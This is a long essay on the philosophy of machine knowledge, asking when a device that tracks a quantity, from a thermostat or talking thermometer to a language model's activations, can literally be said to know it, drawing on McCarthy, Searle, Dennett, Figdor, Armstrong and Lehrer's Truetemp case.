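# When does a machine that represents a quantity know it? Literal and metaphorical knowledge in machines

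## What the question asks

People often say that a thermostat knows the room is cold, that a phone knows how far its owner has walked, or that a chatbot knows the population of Lima. Philosophers call a statement that someone or something knows something a knowledge attribution. Many knowledge attributions to machines concern quantities, and many of these machines contain an internal state that rises and falls with the quantity. Philosophers of mind and epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask whether such a state ever amounts to knowledge in the ordinary sense. Computer scientists, who can now read some quantities off the internal states of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have begun to ask this too.

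A temperature sensor on a computer's processor writes the number 71 into a register (a small slot of memory). A program copies the number to the screen, which shows "71 °C", and the processor is in fact at 71 °C. Someone who sees the screen might say that the computer knows its temperature. The question is what, if anything, an engineer would have to add to make that literally true. Possible answers range from nothing at all to the view that no addition would be enough. Most positions lie between these, and they differ mainly over what knowing requires beyond a number that matches the facts.

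### Tracking and representation

The register already does one thing that knowledge seems to need, which is to vary with the temperature. A state *tracks* a quantity when it varies reliably with that quantity. Tracking is common and cheap. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein put thermometers next to smoke: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the idea exact with mutual information, a measure from information theory:

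$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

The entropy of $X$, $H(X)$, is the average surprise in finding out the value of $X$, and $H(X|Y)$ is the average surprise that remains for someone who already has the value of $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, $H(X) - H(X|Y)$ is zero.

Suppose the processor is always at 41, 51, 61 or 71 °C, each for a quarter of the time. Learning its current temperature then provides two bits of information. A perfect sensor leaves no uncertainty, so the register carries both bits. A sensor stuck at 71 carries none, even when the processor is at 71 °C. A sensor that always reads ten degrees too high carries both bits, although every number it writes is false.

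So tracking a quantity is different from representing it accurately, and calling a reading false assumes something about what the reading is supposed to represent. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who built a theory of mind on information, saw this difficulty. Feser (2010), also a philosopher, explains it on his blog with the example of metal that expands as the temperature rises. The expansion is a natural sign of the rise, and a natural sign can never mislead, because it indicates whatever caused it. In Dretske's own example, a doorbell malfunctions and rings with nobody at the door. Taken as a natural sign, the ringing indicates the malfunction, not a visitor.

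A state of that sort is neither right nor wrong. A representation of the temperature as 71 °C is correct only if the temperature is 71 °C, and a natural sign has no such condition. This is the reason for holding that a state that cannot be wrong represents nothing. Dretske and Ruth Millikan, among others, explained error by appeal to function. The bell is meant to signal visitors, and it fails to do so when a fault sets it off. Likewise, the computer's makers put the sensor there to give the temperature in degrees Celsius, so a 71 in the register is an error whenever the processor is at 61.

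A state *represents* a quantity, then, when it tracks the quantity, the system uses the state because of that tracking, and the state can be wrong about the quantity. These conditions are close to three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for language models in 2023. The second condition excludes states that carry information about a quantity but aren't used for that information. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it as well as about the streets, but a driver uses only the information about the streets. Someone who used the map to mop up milk would use none of its information.

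Yetman rejects the requirement that a representation be able to err. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works for a driver who stays on the highways, and an accurate map reliably misleads an owner who lines it up backwards. Since success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation, he argues, misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. His examples do count against equating error with failed behaviour. But a map that gets the side streets wrong is still a representation that can err, so he has not given an example of one that cannot. He also notes that knowledge cannot be false and is presumably a representation all the same. That is true, but the same state would be a mistake if things were not as it represents them.

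Errors that never vary are harder to explain. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) argues that theories which explain representation by tracking struggle to allow for a state that misrepresents in the same way every time. On a crude tracking theory, when the sensor that reads ten degrees high writes 71, the 71 stands for 61 °C, so the sensor is always right. One can appeal to what the sensor's makers intended, but that appeal is harder to make for a trained neural network, because nobody assigned meanings to its internal states.

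### The conditions on knowledge

A machine can represent a quantity incorrectly, so representing a quantity is not enough for knowing it. The knowledge at issue is mostly knowledge *that* something is so, which philosophers call propositional knowledge. On the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes, a person knows that something is so if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. A man who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

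In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true only by luck. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher, gave the example of a desert traveller who sees a mirage, concludes that there is water ahead, and finds water under a rock at that spot. The traveller had a justified true belief but did not know that there was water ahead, so justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge.

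Philosophers have proposed many repairs, and none has won wide acceptance. Robert Nozick required that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false, which is tracking applied to belief. Most epistemologists now reject that requirement, but it identifies what is wrong with the stuck sensor, which would show 71 at any temperature.

If the computer's sensor works, the reading is true. Justification seems an odd thing to require of a machine or an animal. Dretske dropped the requirement because he wanted an account on which a frog or a dog could know things. He thought a reliable process for producing true beliefs was enough. A good sensor is reliable, but the computer lacks the belief that knowledge requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is outright belief, something close to being sure or committed, and a number moving from a register to a screen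 does not look much like a commitment.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives a broader definition that does not mention belief, on which to know is to have information and be able to use it to guide action. L.A. Paul uses this definition in her theory of machine knowledge. It fits Stalnaker's general view, as summarised in the blog post *Stalnaker against internalism*, that attributing beliefs and desires to a subject means describing, at a high level, its dispositions to behave, its functional organisation and its causal relations to its surroundings. None of these obviously excludes a machine. Related views appear in an older dispute about knowing how to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a radical position on which knowing that something is so is a kind of know-how.

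The broader definition may include too much. If the computer switches on a fan whenever the register passes 80, the number guides an action in a minimal sense, but few people would call that knowledge. Several accounts therefore require flexible use, which is the ability to use one piece of information for many tasks, including new ones.

Specialists disagree about whether machines know things. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 105 people, including roughly fifty philosophers and forty computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things and 54% said that they do not. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The sample was small and the models were those of 2024. The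 two groups also differed over definitions. About half of the computer scientists accepted that knowledge is simply true belief, and about half of the philosophers rejected this, so some of the disagreement about machines is probably about what the word "know" means.

### Literal, metaphorical and technical attributions

One sentence of the form "it knows the temperature" can make three quite different claims.

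A literal attribution is true in the ordinary sense of "know". A nurse who has just read a thermometer knows that her patient's temperature is 39 °C.

A metaphorical claim that something knows is apt only as a comparison with something that literally knows. People who say "My knee knows when it is going to rain" may be reporting a real correlation between an ache and the weather, but they aren't crediting the knee with an opinion. Jo Mackiewicz, an English professor at Iowa State University who studied how writers use mental verbs for AI, said on the science news site SciTechDaily that these verbs help people relate to machines but also risk blurring the line between human and machine abilities.

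A technical attribution is true in a newly defined sense. The "known networks" in a laptop's settings are the wireless networks whose details the laptop has stored, and by that definition the laptop knows them, whether or not it has a mind. Research on language models also has a technical sense of "know". According to Fierro and colleagues, much of the field has followed a 2019 proposal by Petroni and colleagues, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Because one correct completion is enough, a model could know the capital of Germany in this sense and still answer "Hamburg" when the question is worded differently. We would not ordinarily say that a person who did that knew the capital.

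Epistemologists disagree about which uses of "know" are literal, even when the word is applied to people. Someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria usually wants the number who would answer "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Some epistemologists conclude that "know" has a weak literal sense that requires only true belief, while others call this loose talk. The same dispute applies to a machine that meets only a weak standard, so anyone who says whether it knows has to state the standard they are using.

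### Knowing and experiencing

The question is about knowledge, not about what, if anything, it is like to be the machine. The blog post *Doing and Feeling* defines a conscious state as one "that it feels like something to be in", which excludes the unfelt "internal inspection" in a burglar alarm or a chatbot. Knowledge and experience can occur separately. A woman in dreamless sleep still knows her address, and a man who wakes with a fever feels hot but may have no idea what his temperature is. Representation does not need experience either. Yetman models it on the subconscious map or feature detector of cognitive science, which its owner need not be aware of.

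Saying that a machine knows its temperature leaves open whether it feels warm, or feels anything. Someone who holds that only conscious beings have beliefs will conclude that a machine without experience knows nothing, but that view needs its own defence.

### Language models and their activations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from those below it, using information from earlier positions in the text. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. The network uses the final activation to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Training adjusts the parameters, the fixed numbers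 inside the layers, to improve the predictions. Activations change with the input, so they are the natural place to look for something like the computer's register. Because they aren't labeled, researchers look for a quantity in them by fitting a probe, a simple function that estimates the quantity from the activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual kind, a linear classifier on the activations of one layer. Much of this literature, including *Probing Classifiers* (2021), uses "representation" for whatever a layer computes, which is a far weaker sense than the one defined above.

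### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to each of the eight cases below, which range from a thermostat to an AI agent with a limited budget. The questions are meant for comparing the cases and are not a definition of knowledge from the literature.

1. Does a state of the system track the quantity?
2. Does the system use that state?
3. Can the system put the information to new uses?
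4. Can the system detect and correct an error in it?

A successful probe is evidence of tracking and of little else. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed experimentally that a probe can reliably recover a property from a network that cannot use that property for its task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the general worry that finding information in the activations shows only a correlation and does not establish that the information contributes to the output. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, in which we deliberately change the state to see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the state has the supposed content. If we overwrite the 71 in the computer's register with 50, the screen shows "50 °C", so the computer does use its register, if only for display.

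A system differs from a list of prepared answers if it can put information to new uses. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which is perfectly accurate but no help with 13 × 12.

A system that represents a quantity must be capable of getting it wrong, but detecting the error takes something more. A person who reads 71 °C off the thermometer in her living room concludes that the thermometer is broken, whereas a computer with a single faulty sensor goes on displaying 71. With a second sensor and a program to compare the two, the computer could flag a mismatch, but it would need further information to decide which sensor to trust.

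The answers bear on different requirements for knowledge, so they do not add up to a score. Tracking gives at most the reliability that Dretske asked for, and tracking and use together come close to meeting the most generous reading of Stalnaker's definition. New uses and the correction of errors bear more on belief, the condition that the computer seemed not to meet. A believer can ordinarily use a belief for purposes nobody foresaw and give it up when the evidence counts against it.

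## A thermostat said to have beliefs

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, a band of two metals joined face to face. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends further as the room warms. Its free end opens and closes a switch in the wire to the furnace. The householder turns a dial to choose the set point, the temperature the thermostat should maintain. With the dial at 20 °C, the strip closes the switch and starts the furnace when the room cools to 19 °C, and opens the switch when the room warms to 21 °C. Between those temperatures the switch stays as it was, which keeps the furnace from starting and stopping every few seconds.

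The bend of the strip tracks the temperature over a wide range, but the switch uses very little of that information. The furnace responds the same way whether the room is at 5 °C or 15 °C. The thermostat can also be wrong. Its makers put the strip there to respond to the room, but a candle under it will shut off the heat in a freezing house. So the thermostat represents the room as too cold or too hot, though it hardly represents the temperature as a number.

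### McCarthy's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy said that a thermostat has beliefs. He ascribed exactly three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be all right. On his account, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

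McCarthy separated two standards for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he still held that doing so was legitimate, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

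Ascribing beliefs to a machine becomes more useful as the machine becomes harder to inspect. Even a programmer who has a program's complete text may be unable to observe its present state, and a full simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. "It believes that your quota is used up" may then be the shortest way for her to say what she knows. McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological because they come from the limits of the person describing the machine.

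McCarthy proposed two kinds of definition to say when an ascription is correct. One is definition relative to an approximate theory, in which a concept has meaning only inside a simplified theory and can be no more precise than that theory. His example is a skier who falls. One instructor says the skier would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and another blames how he distributed his weight. They watch a film and agree that it was the knees. They can agree without imagining a whole alternative world because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables, so one can change while the other stays fixed.

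Let $u = f(x, y, z)$, with $f(1,1,1) = 3$ and $f(2,1,1) = 5$. If all three variables equal 1, the counterfactual "if $x$ were 2, $u$ would be 5" is true in the theory, because it means changing $x$ while $y$ and $z$ stay fixed. In the world, changing $x$ might also change $y$.

A theory of the thermostat needs only a belief, a goal and a command that depends on both. "If it had believed that the room was too hot, it would have turned the furnace off" is true in that theory because changing the belief while keeping the goal changes the command. The physical thermostat has no equally simple change. Someone could heat the room, light a candle or push the metal strip with a finger, and the differences between these don't appear in the theory.

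The other kind is a second-order structural definition. For a single machine whose workings we understand, we can write a predicate $B(s, p)$ that is true when the machine, in state $s$, believes the sentence $p$. McCarthy thought no single formula of this kind could cover every machine, so he defined what makes such a predicate good. His second-order predicate $\beta(W, M, B)$ is true when $B$ is a good notion of belief for machine $M$ in world $W$. A good $B$ ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not those beliefs are true.

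McCarthy gave deliberately vague criteria for a good $B$. The set of beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of its members and be as consistent as possible. New beliefs should come from observation, communication or inference. If we count some of the beliefs as goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. Anything it asserts should be among its beliefs, unless we think it is lying. Sometimes we will want to ascribe beliefs about its own state. A $B$ that ascribes fewer beliefs is better if it explains as much, so we ascribe none to a stone.

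For the thermostat set at 20 °C, $B$ looks like this:

| State of the strip | Belief that $B$ ascribes | Message to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| bent as at 19 °C or below | "The room is too cold" | turn on |
| bent as at temperatures between 19 and 21 °C | "The room is OK" | none |
| bent as at 21 °C or above | "The room is too hot" | turn off |

This $B$ meets the criteria fairly well. Each belief arises from observation, and each command is what the goal requires, given the belief. The set of beliefs is consistent because the thermostat never has more than one belief at a time. The criteria about inference, assertion and introspection don't apply, because the thermostat doesn't reason, issues only commands, and doesn't believe that it believes anything.

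Economy may even be a reason to drop one of the three beliefs McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat. Without "The room is OK", the other two still explain every command, since the thermostat sends no message in the middle range.

More than one set of beliefs may also fit the same machine. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where two unrelated solutions almost never fit the same text unless the text is very short. His rule is that a machine believes $p$ only if every reasonably good $B$ says so. But he offered a rival $B$ for the thermostat, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and said it wasn't clear which $B$ was better. If the room is at 17 °C, the rival ascribes "It is 17 °C" and the original does not. The original ascribes "The room is too cold", which also follows obviously from the rival's two beliefs. By McCarthy's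 rule, then, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold but has no belief about how many degrees it is.

McCarthy moved from belief to knowledge with little preamble. He asked whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wanted to say yes, because ascribing this knowledge to the thermostat would help someone trying to repair it. His argument appeals to usefulness and does not show that the thermostat meets the conditions for knowledge.

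### Searle on the hunk of metal

The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), took McCarthy's claim as a warning about artificial intelligence in general. The paper is best known for its Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese. Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding.

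Searle observed that people say a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He thought these sayings were metaphors that proved nothing, and that we find them natural because our tools are extensions of our purposes. McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs was different because he meant it literally. To accept it, we would have to accept that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children do.

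Searle objected that a science of the mind has to distinguish minds from everything else. If thermostats have beliefs, telephones and livers perhaps do too, and a theory that allows this no longer explains what is special about minds. He also required the difference to be intrinsic to the systems, because otherwise any observer could treat hurricanes as mental and people as not. He took it as a fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and he said that the study of the mind starts from this fact and that he was asserting it without argument.

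He hinted at an argument when he said that a real belief must be able to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. Some of these look optional, since a calm person's belief that the room is cold is still a belief. Strength matters more. A person becomes less sure the room is cold when she notices she has a fever, whereas nothing inside the thermostat could make its state more or less confident.

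McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery, and that telephones and light switches have none. The 1979 paper had noted that cars are more complex than thermostats yet harder to credit with beliefs, so complexity isn't what matters. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in the number system although nobody would have invented numbers just to count single things. He also gave the example of a child who hears that a candle will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot, and understands at once what will happen.

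The reply answers the objection about telephones, but it strengthens Searle's other complaint, that this view puts belief in the eye of the beholder. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a system when doing so best expresses *someone's* knowledge of it. A child may need the word "think" to describe a thermostat and a heating engineer may not, so whether the thermostat has beliefs would depend on who is describing it.

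Searle's distinction between literal and metaphorical belief is usually put in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. A person's belief about the room has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the room however anyone else interprets it. The thermostat has only *as-if* intentionality, since it behaves as if it had a belief. Murphy (2014), a blogger, quotes another of Searle's examples, a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the fuel mixture. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, lists a third kind between the two, derived intentionality. The numerals on the thermostat's dial have this kind, since they really do stand for temperatures, but only because people use them that way. One could say the same of the switch, whose makers meant its closing to signal a cold room. That would explain how a thermostat can be in error without believing anything.

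### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that belief can be objective without being intrinsic. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict from its material constitution and the laws of physics. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it works as its designer intended, as we do when predicting when an alarm clock will ring. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and voluminously from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

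Dennett saw that this might count too many things as believers. A lectern would count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excluded it because we already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the stance adds no predictive power.

A harder problem was that belief seemed to depend on the observer. Robert Nozick had suggested to Dennett that superintelligent Martians might predict human beings from physics alone, as engineers predict thermostats, which seemed to imply that we would not be believers from their point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, and still not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. He held that we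 are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

The thermostat is Dennett's simplest example of something with beliefs. He granted it about half a dozen, "going along with the gag", including one about whether the boiler is on. McCarthy ascribed no belief about the boiler to his thermostat. The device's behaviour can't show which list is right, just as a very short cryptogram can have more than one solution.

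Dennett then withdrew some of the content he had attributed to the thermostat's beliefs. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it were connected differently. Its inner workings support only a belief that some A is too F and a disposition to do K about it. The state is about this room's temperature only because of what the device is attached to.

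Suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We also have it choose the fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more sources and more consequences, and makes the device harder to move to another job. A mechanism that reasons about shivering, Winnipeg and fuel prices will not run a train. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practically possible, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

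Dennett found "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. A simple thermostat has a minimal representation of the world, fancier ones have richer representations, and people are at the far end of the same scale. He added that the differences of degree are so large that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding how a person works inside.

Searle had already rejected a similar proposal, the robot reply, which adds a camera and moving limbs to the computer. He argued that the man in the Chinese room could process symbols from the camera and send symbols to the limbs without knowing that he was doing either, so the additions would contribute no understanding. Dennett's deeper disagreement with Searle is over whether people have intrinsic intentionality. He denied that they do in a later essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, so on his view lacking it does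 not set the thermostat apart from us.

That dispute matters a great deal for a sophisticated robot but much less for a thermostat, to which even Dennett attributes beliefs with almost no content. The lack of a sharp line between things that have beliefs and things that don't doesn't show that a thermostat has them, just as one grain isn't a heap even though no exact number of grains marks where a heap begins. Dennett's definition also requires that the intentional stance allow many predictions, and it allows only two about a thermostat, that it will turn the heat on and that it will turn it off.

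### When is "knows" a metaphor?

An electric blanket came with a leaflet warning that the blanket's control, if left on a radiator, would "think" the entire room was hot. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, argued that the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks. The writer used them to hedge, but that doesn't settle whether "think" is a metaphor. Philosophers have debated that question mostly in biology, where scientists write that neurons prefer, plants decide and bacteria converse.

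Carrie Figdor, in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), defends the view that such statements are literal. On this view, which she calls Literalism, a verb such as "decide" refers to the same activity in a fruit fly as in a person. In *1. The Problem*, a blog post about the book, she names three rival views: that the statements are nonsense, that they are metaphors, or that they use the verbs in a new technical sense. She thinks psychology is going through a change like the one the periodic table brought to our concepts of substances. People once identified gold and water by how they looked and felt, and later used chemistry to correct those judgments. Similarly, she argues, we learned what deciding is from the human case, but that case need not remain the standard for it.

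Anyone who calls a use metaphorical therefore needs an account of the word's meaning on which it can't apply literally outside the human case. Figdor suspects that most such accounts assume what they set out to prove. It is fair to demand such an account from Searle, who treats his own case as the standard.

Her claim is limited, though. Literalism concerns how to interpret a statement, not whether it is true. "The thermostat knows that the room is cold" could be literal in her sense but false, in which case it would not be a literal attribution as defined earlier, since those must be true. She also considers only scientific literature, not popular writing, which presumably includes blanket leaflets. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she says that the present restriction to living things is an empirical matter and that advances in artificial intelligence may lift it.

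So extending the view to thermostats would require scientific evidence that they do what people do when they know things. For fruit flies, Figdor relies on a mathematical model of decision-making that fits both flies and people. A model of feedback control also fits both thermostats and people, but in people it best fits shivering and sweating, which keep the body's temperature steady even when a person is asleep and unaware of how warm she is. At most, Figdor's method shows that a thermostat regulates temperature, which a body can do without knowledge.

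The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that such statements are nonsense. Their target is how neuroscientists write about the brain. The review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of their examples: Francis Crick says that the brain believes, Colin Blakemore that it knows, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Harry Smit and Hacker define it in a 2014 abstract, reprinted in Syscoi's *The Mereological Fallacy* (2026), as ascribing to parts of an animal psychological predicates that apply only to the behaving animal as a whole. They add that it is strictly an incoherence, not a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad inference.

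Figdor replies that rules about parts and wholes hold for some kinds of thing and not for others. She concedes that a flower does not consist of little flowers, but says activities are different. When a wheel rotates, for example, so do its parts. The two sides disagree about whether knowing resembles rotating in this respect.

A thermostat is not part of an animal, so the charge does not directly apply to it. Treating it as part of a heating system does not help, because "the heating system knows that the room is cold" is no easier to accept. A different part of Bennett and Hacker's view counts against the thermostat. According to Metapsychology's *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review of a later book on the debate, they hold that words like "knows" apply only to whole human beings or to organisms suitably like them. A thermostat has no face or voice, and it does not behave as if it minds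 the cold.

This explains why the attribution sounds wrong, but calling it nonsense goes too far. The child who hears about the candle understands the sentence and can act on it, as one would expect of a metaphor. *Does the Brain Think?* (2022) proposes that "the brain thinks" is instead a synecdoche, a way of saying that the person thinks. That reading does not carry over to thermostats, because the furnace still comes on at 19 °C in an empty house, where there is nobody whose knowledge the sentence could describe.

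### Strip and switch

One practical test is to replace the knowledge claim with a description of the mechanism and see whether any predictions are lost. For a single thermostat with a strip, none are. "It knows that the room is cold" and "The strip has bent far enough to close the switch" both predict that the furnace will start. The mechanical description also covers the candle, which warms the strip but not the room, and extends easily to the cut wires. It also supports predictions that the knowledge claim does not, for example that dirt on the contacts will stop the current.

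A description of the strip doesn't cover all thermostats, since a digital one has no strip. McCarthy pointed out that the three beliefs he ascribes to thermostats stay the same from one model to the next while the mechanisms differ. But the design stance also lets us describe all of them, without mentioning beliefs, by saying that a thermostat turns the heat on when the room falls below the set point by a certain margin. With one description for the particular device and another for the whole class, we can make the same predictions without saying that a thermostat "knows" anything.

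In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition" on ascribing beliefs. The ascription must unite episodes of behavior that no single explanation of the mechanism covers. A hungry animal, for example, looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those episodes. "It does what it thinks will get it food" unites them. The thermostat fails the condition because one short account of its mechanism covers everything it does.

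Failing the test shows that the attribution is unnecessary, but not that it is false or figurative. Nozick's Martians could predict our movements using physics alone, without mentioning beliefs, and our beliefs would be no less real. A better way to judge whether a word is used metaphorically is to see how many of its ordinary implications still hold. A woman who knows that the room is cold can close a window, fetch a sweater, warn a guest, or answer when someone asks. She can work out that the pipes may freeze. If she finds a draught blowing on her thermometer, she can change her mind. Nearly all of these implications fail for a thermostat, which only turns on the heat.

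McCarthy refused in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". He was right about any single X, since a paralysed man can know that a room is cold without fetching a sweater. But a thermostat does almost none of the things X could stand for, so "it knows" fails McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy, which is that the phrase should express the same information about a machine as about a person.

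The thermostat falls short on two of the four questions. It tracks the temperature and uses the result, but it cannot put the information to a new use, because its switch connects only to the furnace. A technician could connect it to a water tank, as in Dennett's example, but with a float in place of the strip, its state would no longer carry information about temperature. It also cannot detect an error, because it has nothing to compare the strip with. In the ordinary sense, then, "it knows that the room is cold" is most plausibly an apt metaphor. In the technical sense given by McCarthy's $B$, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold. Stalnaker's broad, action-guiding definition might count that belief as knowledge, but only on a reading that also attributes knowledge to the fan switch on a processor.

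McCarthy knew how little his thermostat could do because the heating in his own house had failed. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered which of the thermostats had a false belief. None did, because the controls had tried to shut off the hot water but a valve had stuck. He saw no reason to say that the system knew it couldn't stop the water, and it had no way to report the failure or work around it. In the 1983 article he imagined a climate controller that recognises each member of the family, remembers their preferences, and works out compromises. A user who is too hot might suspect that the controller has confused her with Grandpa, or that the valve is stuck. McCarthy remarked that in the second case it ought to complain. She could not replace those hypotheses with a description of a strip and a switch, and even the designer would need to mention what the controller has recorded about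 each person and the several decisions that depend on those records.

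## A thermometer that speaks its reading

A talking thermometer, of the kind blind people use, contains a sensor, a chip and a loudspeaker. The sensor's electrical resistance changes with its temperature. When someone presses a button, the chip converts the resistance into degrees and plays a recording of the matching words, such as "eighteen degrees". Unlike McCarthy's thermostat, which could only turn a furnace on and off, this device produces the words a person would use to state what she knows, and in a good one they are nearly always correct.

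A puzzle about a talking thermometer probably comes from *Knowledge Puzzles* (Hetherington, 1996), an introduction to epistemology that opens each topic with a puzzle. You look at a reliable thermometer and raise your eyebrows, and it tells you the temperature. Does it know the temperature? Most people who say no will say that thermometers have no beliefs. They then have to decide whether people who have beliefs but are otherwise like good thermometers know the temperature. If the thermometer lacked only belief, these people do know it. Those who say no also have to say whether they have any better evidence that a friend knows the temperature than that the thermometer does.

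### Armstrong's model

The philosopher David Armstrong thought that such people do know. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) he used the thermometer as a model for non-inferential knowledge, which is knowledge that a person doesn't infer from other beliefs, such as seeing that there is a cup on the table. A false belief is like a wrong reading. A belief that is true by luck is like the reading of a stuck sensor that happens to be right. Non-inferential knowledge is like a correct reading on a good thermometer, where laws of nature connect the reading to the temperature.

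Armstrong stated the connection formally. A person knows non-inferentially that a thing is $J$ if she believes it, it is true, and she is in some condition $H$ for which the following holds as a matter of natural law:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big[Hx \rightarrow (B_x(Jy) \rightarrow Jy)\big]$$

In words, anyone in condition $H$ who believes of something that it is $J$ is right. The condition allows for limited reliability. A thermometer that works only between −20 and 50 °C is still good within that range, and a woman with poor night vision can see in daylight that a cup is on the table.

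The formula doesn't require her to have reasons or to know that she is in condition $H$. Philosophers call this kind of view externalism, because facts outside the believer's awareness can determine whether her true belief is knowledge. The thermometer still knows nothing on Armstrong's account, because the formula requires a belief. He borrowed Frank Ramsey's idea that a belief is a map by which we steer, and a thermometer does not steer anything.

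### Mr Truetemp

In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), the American philosopher Keith Lehrer described what he took to be a counterexample to Armstrong's model. A surgeon implants a "tempucomp" in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device combines a very accurate thermometer with a computer that generates thoughts. Its sensor, on his scalp, is no bigger than a pinhead, and Truetemp has no idea that the device is there. He thinks that the temperature is 104 °F (40 °C), which it is, and accepts the thought without reflection. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. Lehrer said that Truetemp surely doesn't know the temperature, because he has correct information but no idea that it is correct.

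Lehrer was arguing against reliabilism, the view, associated mainly with Alvin Goldman, that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* attributes the problem to luck. The tempucomp makes Truetemp's beliefs reliable, but from his own point of view they are reliable only by luck.

Reliabilists and their allies have answered in several ways. Alvin Plantinga, whose own theory of knowledge the case also threatened, replied that Truetemp has a *defeater*, a belief that undermines another belief (quoted in exapologist 2010, *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample*). Truetemp presumably thinks that he is built like other people and that none of them can sense temperatures this way, and everyone he meets scoffs or smiles when he claims that he can. These details would give him a reason for doubt, but Lehrer can tell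 the story without them. If Truetemp has no opinion about other people's abilities and has never mentioned his thoughts to anyone, he has no defeater, and many readers will still hesitate to say that he knows the temperature.

A second reply appeals to intellectual virtue. Howard Sankey, in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (2022), considers two theories on which knowledge must come from the believer's virtues. One counts reliable faculties such as sight and memory as virtues, and the other counts character traits such as care and open-mindedness. Sankey argues that Truetemp's beliefs come from neither kind of virtue. The claim about character is easy to accept, since Truetemp never checks anything. The claim about faculties needs more support, because a woman with a cochlear implant can know that the phone is ringing even though a surgeon gave her the device.

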